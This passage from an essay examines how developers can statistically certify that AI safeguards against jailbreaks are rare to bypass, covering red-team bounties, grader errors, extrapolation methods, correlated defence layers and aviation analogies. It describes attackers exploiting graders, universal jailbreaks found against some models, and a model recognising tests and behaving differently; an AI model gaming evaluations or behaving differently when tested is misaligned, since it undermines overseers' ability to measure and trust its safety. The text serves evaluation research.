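Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This works only if harmful answers are about as common in the campaign as in the set used to measure precision. In Gao's set, nearly half the answers were harmful, and the classifier's precision was 83.5%. With one bypass in a million attempts and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision is about 0.1%, even if the grader catches every bypass. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports recall and the false-alarm rate, which are more useful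 here because neither depends on how common bypasses are.

Attackers also look for the grader's mistakes when they can benefit from them. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first bounty mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded the questions and also got very long answers that collected points through volume. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same weakness in automated attacks that count as successful once the grader flags any one answer. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack works. For a zero-failure test, a developer should instead have people review every flagged answer and set the grader to flag borderline answers too, since false alarms then only take up reviewers' time.

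The corrections for clustering and missed bypasses multiply. Certifying a bypass rate below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean attempts under ideal conditions, but roughly 137,000 with 198 attempts per person, a within-person correlation (ρ) of 0.01 and a grader that catches 64.8% of bypasses. No similar multiplier corrects for attackers who were not sampled.

### The value of an imperfect bound

Kaur accepts most of these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that such tests are nearly worthless. A clean result gives an upper bound on the bypass rate, even when that bound is too weak to certify the target rate, and the developer loses nothing by publishing it.

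This is a good argument for publishing bounds along with the attackers, rules and grader used to obtain them. The bound of one in 190,000 for the two-stage system is still valid for the bounty's participants, even though experts later turned out to have succeeded elsewhere. It is also useful, because many would-be attackers are probably less skilled than people competing for a $35,000 prize. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release if the main worry is a skilled team with months to work.

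In its post about the production system, Anthropic stresses that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for it, but doesn't mention that outside experts broke the two-stage system, which had a bounty almost three times as large. The production system may be harder for such experts to break, but the results of its own bounty are little evidence of that.

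## Alternatives to running millions of attempts

No reported campaign against a single system has come close to three million attempts without a bypass, which would certify a bypass rate of one in a million. A developer who can't make that many attempts has to replace the missing ones with an assumption, and the claimed rate is then only as reliable as that assumption.

### How far a clean result can shift the odds

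In a single-author paper published in July 2026, Kaur offers a way to calculate when more attempts stop being worthwhile. The *evidential ceiling* of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a safeguard is unacceptable rather than acceptable, within a fixed testing budget. Kaur claims no new mathematics.

Let u be the unacceptable bypass rate and s the acceptable one. A test of n attempts comes out clean with probability (1 − u)^n in the first case and (1 − s)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result,

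Λ = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]^n,

which multiplies the odds that the safeguard is unacceptable. Kaur usually sets s to half of u. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a tester who began with even odds should end at about 14 to one in favour of the lower rate. With an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the tester ends at only 1.3 to one.

For small rates, ln Λ is close to −n(u − s). If s is half of u, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of at least two only when

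u ≥ 2 × ln 2 / n.

With a budget of 100,000 independent attempts, this gives Kaur's boundary of one in 72,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000.

The boundary depends on the inputs. Requiring a tenfold shift raises it to about one in 22,000. Comparing the unacceptable rate with one ten times lower, instead of half as high, lowers it to about one in 130,000. The budget can also be larger, since all four of Anthropic's later classifier campaigns made more than 100,000 queries. For the largest, with 695,000 queries, the boundary would be about one in 500,000 if the queries were independent, which they were not.

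Kaur also calculates when a single bypass is stronger evidence than a clean result. In a test of 520 attempts, this happens when the unacceptable rate is below about one in 750. If that rate is one in 10,000, a clean result shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one bypass nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. A tester worried about rare bypasses therefore learns more from finding one than from another few hundred failed attempts.

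### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a rate of one in 100, and none has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful answers 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

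The suites do worse at telling two models apart. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% on the smallest suite, XSTest, to 59% on the largest, SafetyBench. For harms that occur 8% of the time, half of the suites can reliably detect a drop to 4%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

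This audits only sample sizes. It takes the number of prompts from each suite, and the harm rates are Kaur's assumptions. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all of this and includes the two suites because developers cite them for the same kind of claim.

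Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers. Only one result in them included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

### Tests that separate weak safeguards from strong ones

Nothing in the formula for Λ requires prompts chosen in advance. Kaur replaces u and s with the chances that a whole red-team campaign succeeds, q₁ against an unacceptable safeguard and q₀ against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then shifts the odds toward safety by

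(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable safeguards and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a safeguard, the odds that the safeguard is acceptable rise ninefold, and three independent failures raise them by a factor of 729. If the unacceptable bypass rate is one in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a bypass to match one failed campaign.

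A campaign that breaks 90% of unacceptable safeguards and 85% of acceptable ones provides little evidence about a safeguard. Five failures in a row raise the odds that the safeguard is acceptable by a factor of 7.6, less than one failure of the better campaign does. A red team with a high success rate is therefore informative only if that rate falls sharply against good safeguards. Kaur made up all of these rates to illustrate the formula, and nobody appears to have published real ones.

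To measure q₁, the tester needs a *positive control*, a system the developer already knows to be unacceptable, on which red-teamers run exactly the same procedure. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often red-teamers succeed against them. Without that figure, a failed campaign could result from either a strong safeguard or a weak red team.

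The control has to be repeated too. If ten independent campaigns all break it, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 74%, and a failed campaign against the real safeguard shifts the odds by a factor of 3.5 instead of 9. Showing with the same confidence that q₁ is at least 90% takes 29 successes in 29 campaigns. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a safeguard the developer knows is acceptable, but an upper limit on q₀ is enough for a conservative calculation.

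FAR.AI's search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*. The Grok results are close to a positive control because they show that the attacks can work. The search is therefore evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break than the Grok models, but it is much weaker evidence that they are hard enough to break.

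The apparent saving in attempts may also not be real. Suppose that an unacceptable safeguard has a bypass rate of one in 10,000, an acceptable one has a rate of one in 100,000, and red-teamers do no better than random attempts. Breaking the unacceptable safeguard 90% of the time then takes about 23,000 queries, and a clean campaign of that size shifts the odds towards the safeguard being acceptable by a factor of about eight. Counting the campaign as one trial doesn't reduce the number of queries. The method saves attempts only if skilled people find weaknesses much faster than chance would. Testing on a control can show this only for the weaknesses the control contains, and a new safeguard may have others. Kaur adds that q₁ would look higher than it is if the model recognised a test and behaved differently.

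### Predicting rare successes from common ones

Another approach is to measure how attack success grows over a few attempts and extrapolate to many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester. SABER uses a test with n tries per request to predict the share of harmful requests that an attacker will get answered at least once in a larger number of tries, N.

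SABER gives each request its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. When N is large, the share of requests still unanswered shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so the prediction is

share answered after N tries = 1 − (1 − share answered after n tries) × (n/N)^α.

A small α means that the share of unanswered requests falls slowly as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues estimated α at 0.37 for attacks on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly scrambled the text. If attackers using that method got answers to 75% of requests in 100 tries, the unanswered share would fall from 25% to 10.7% after 1,000 tries.

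The evaluation of SABER covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two graders. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to establish the true rates, and SABER then predicted the result of 1,000 tries from a sample of 100. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that plugs each request's observed success rate into the formula for at least one success. The simpler method treats zero successes in 100 tries as a success rate of zero, so it predicts that those requests will never be broken.

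SABER tends to err in the dangerous direction, and its prediction was lower than the true share in nine of the 12 combinations. Its largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%. The Beta distribution also fitted the data poorly in three of the 12, usually because too many requests had success rates near 0 or 100%. Feng and colleagues' confidence intervals account for uncertainty about α but not for the possibility that the Beta distribution is the wrong shape.

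A larger problem for safeguard testing is that all the systems in the study were easy to break. In every combination, attackers got answers to at least 72% of the requests within 1,000 tries. SABER needs successes to estimate α, and testing a strong safeguard may produce none. It also extends the curve only tenfold. That would make 300,000 attempts equivalent to three million if the method held at such low rates, which nobody has shown.

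#### When the curve changes shape

Extrapolation also assumes that attackers keep using the same methods. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that inserting strings designed to break a model can change the shape of the curve. Without such a string, the chance that all k sampled answers are safe falls as a power of k, as in SABER. A strong string multiplies this power law by an exponential factor, e^(−μk).

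Suppose again that 25% of requests are unanswered after 100 tries and α is 0.37. SABER predicts that 10.7% will be unanswered after 1,000 tries. If μ is 0.001, the extra factor over the last 900 tries is 0.41, and only 4.3% remain unanswered. The extra factor over the first 100 tries is 0.9, so a small test could easily miss it.

Halder and colleagues saw clear exponential behaviour in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but a larger OpenAI model still followed a power law under attack. Extrapolation may therefore be safer for stronger models. However, the switch from power-law to exponential behaviour depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's training, and a developer can't test attacks that nobody has invented yet.

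#### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to extrapolate even when a test finds no bypass. A query that a model always seems to refuse may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. A tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence, which gives a number for every query instead of a pass or fail.

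One forecasting method gives each test query a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the query produces a particular harmful sentence, and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that the highest score among n queries grows linearly with ln n. If the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, then each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the worst query's −ln p by a third. The forecast is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

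To test this, they used a non-refusing version of Claude to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the normal distribution.

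An error of that size is large for a certificate, because if a developer forecasts a rate of one in a million and is wrong by a factor of 50, the true rate could be one in 20,000. The forecasts come with no confidence level, and the furthest ones covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

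They also worked mostly with the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular statement about how to make chlorine gas, because calculating it takes little computation. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key word, which required sampling each query at least 100 times. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

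#### Making rare answers common

A tester can also estimate a very low rate by making harmful answers more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it, a technique called *importance sampling*. If half of 500 sampled answers are harmful and the harmful ones have an average weight of one in 5,000, the estimated rate for the original model is one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

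The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals and estimates the rate for only one query at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query can change its rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without internal access to the model. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of answers, then search near the prompts that caused them for the most extreme tenth of those. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but for answers that were too long or repetitive, not for misuse. Applying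 the method to misuse would require a measure of harmfulness that rises gradually, which a classifier that only blocks or allows answers doesn't provide. Their prompts come from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

### Multiplying the rates of separate layers

Developers often stack safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse and adding a classifier that checks its answers. If each of three layers lets through 1% of attacks and they fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. Testing the layers separately takes 299 clean attempts per layer, or 897 in total, instead of three million. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same reasoning to reach a failure probability of one in ten billion, but that figure depends on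 the layers failing independently.

For two layers that each let through a share p of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p² + φ × p(1 − p),

where φ is the correlation between their failures. With p at 1%, the results are:

| Correlation (φ) | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 130 |

The last two rows use measured values. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven layers of jailbreak defences on one open model, including text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. The layers' failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75.

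Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how difficult each attack was to stop. This suggests that some attacks were hard for every layer to stop, rather than that the layers shared a specific flaw. But attackers choose the hard ones, so the developer is no better off. Suppose that 1% of attacks are strong and get past any given layer 60% of the time, that the rest get past it 0.4% of the time, and that the layers fail independently within each group. Each layer lets through about 1% of attacks overall. Three layers together let through about one attack in 460, and nearly all of those are strong.

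*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, estimates that 0.045% of attacks would get through its layers in the ideal case where they fail independently. It then adjusts for shared failures by combining that estimate with the rate for the worst layer alone. For three layers that each let through 1% of attacks, weighting the two rates equally in a geometric mean gives one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence. The weighting is a guess, however. *CivicShield* argues that its layers overlap little because they come from fields as different as cryptography and aviation safety, but it concedes that the layers that interpret the meaning of a message probably fail together.

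A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing each layer only on attacks that got past the earlier ones. This method is sound but saves no attempts. If each of the first two layers stops 99% of the attacks that reach it, collecting 299 attacks that get past both takes about three million attempts. The method might still save money, because running prompts through a classifier costs less than generating and grading full answers.

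Some designs with two classifiers, such as Anthropic's two-stage system, aren't layered in this sense, because an attack that gets past the lighter classifier never reaches the stronger one. The pair's bypass rate therefore can't be lower than the first stage's, and the design is safe only if the first stage flags almost everything dangerous.

### Claims about attacker effort

A developer can instead claim that breaking the safeguard takes a certain amount of work. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the red team estimates how the number of harmful requests fulfilled varies with the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines this with estimates of how long a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) would need to cause large-scale harm, and how many novices would persist for that long.

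As a hypothetical example, suppose the project takes a novice eight weeks with an unguarded model, and 10% of those who finish succeed. Based on the red team's curve, getting the necessary answers from the guarded model adds ten weeks. If 20% of novices would persist for eight weeks but only 4% for 18, the share who succeed falls from 2% to 0.4%. The safeguard cuts the risk to a fifth, even though every novice who persists gets past it.

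The main advantage of measuring effort is that effort is what deters people. Unlike a bypass rate per query, the number of hours needed to break a system is still meaningful when attackers learn as they go. Measuring effort also fits how governments and companies already test, which is to give skilled people a fixed time to break a system.

Claims about the effort needed to find a jailbreak are subject to the same statistics, though. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, testers need about 3,000 hours without finding one to show with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. At the pace of Anthropic's production campaign, 114 queries an hour, one jailbreak per 1,000 hours is one per 114,000 queries. That is easier to support than a rate of one in a million only because it is a weaker claim.

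Against a serious team, measuring resistance in hours becomes as impractical as measuring it in queries. Ten people working full time for six months put in about 9,600 hours. To keep their chance of finding a universal jailbreak below 10%, the average time to find one would have to be about 91,000 hours. Demonstrating that would take 273,000 hours of testing without finding one, or about 136 years of work for one person.

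The result also depends on how the red team searches. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared attacks assembled at random from known techniques with attacks combined with expert guidance. On both models that it could break, expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The search method can also change which model looks better. Grok 4.5 blocked all the biological jailbreaks that expert-guided search had found for Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes also stops being valid once someone publishes a working one.

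### Aviation software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbot jailbreaks. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that for software takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids the need for so much testing. They concluded that models that extrapolate from the failures found during debugging still need far too much of it. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions can outvote one version's mistakes. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and nobody can confirm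 that at such low failure rates without just as much testing.

The available evidence was against independence. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites this experiment as a precedent for measuring correlated failures in AI safeguards.

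Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that, without strong prior knowledge, a program that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Other evidence, such as experience with similar programs or the quality of the development process, could add some confidence, but not enough to establish a failure rate of one in a billion. They advised engineers to design systems that don't depend on software that reliable.

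Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station took roughly this approach. Its designers paired the computer system that shuts down the reactor with a simpler system that doesn't use software. This let them set a much lower reliability target for the software, about one failure in 10,000 demands, which is feasible to check by testing.

Civil aviation regulates how companies write software. DO-178B, the industry standard published in 1992, sets requirements for planning, review and testing that become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. It explicitly does not assign a failure rate to software that meets them. Regulators assume that a careful process produces reliable programs, and the safety record of airliners supports this. But badly designed software can still be certified, including the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

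Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US road crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

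Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and small pilot programmes, and adopting regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Self-driving car companies have since relied heavily on data about more common events. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a company can show a difference in injury crashes after a few million miles and argue that deaths will probably show the same difference. This extrapolation rests on long experience of how injuries and deaths are related on the road. Nobody has comparable experience of how small bypasses relate to catastrophic misuse.

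Both industries also have two advantages that AI developers lack. The weather and other drivers don't search for conditions that make a system fail, but attackers do. Crashes are hard to miss, so every mile in service adds evidence, while a developer may never find out that someone got a harmful answer and used it.
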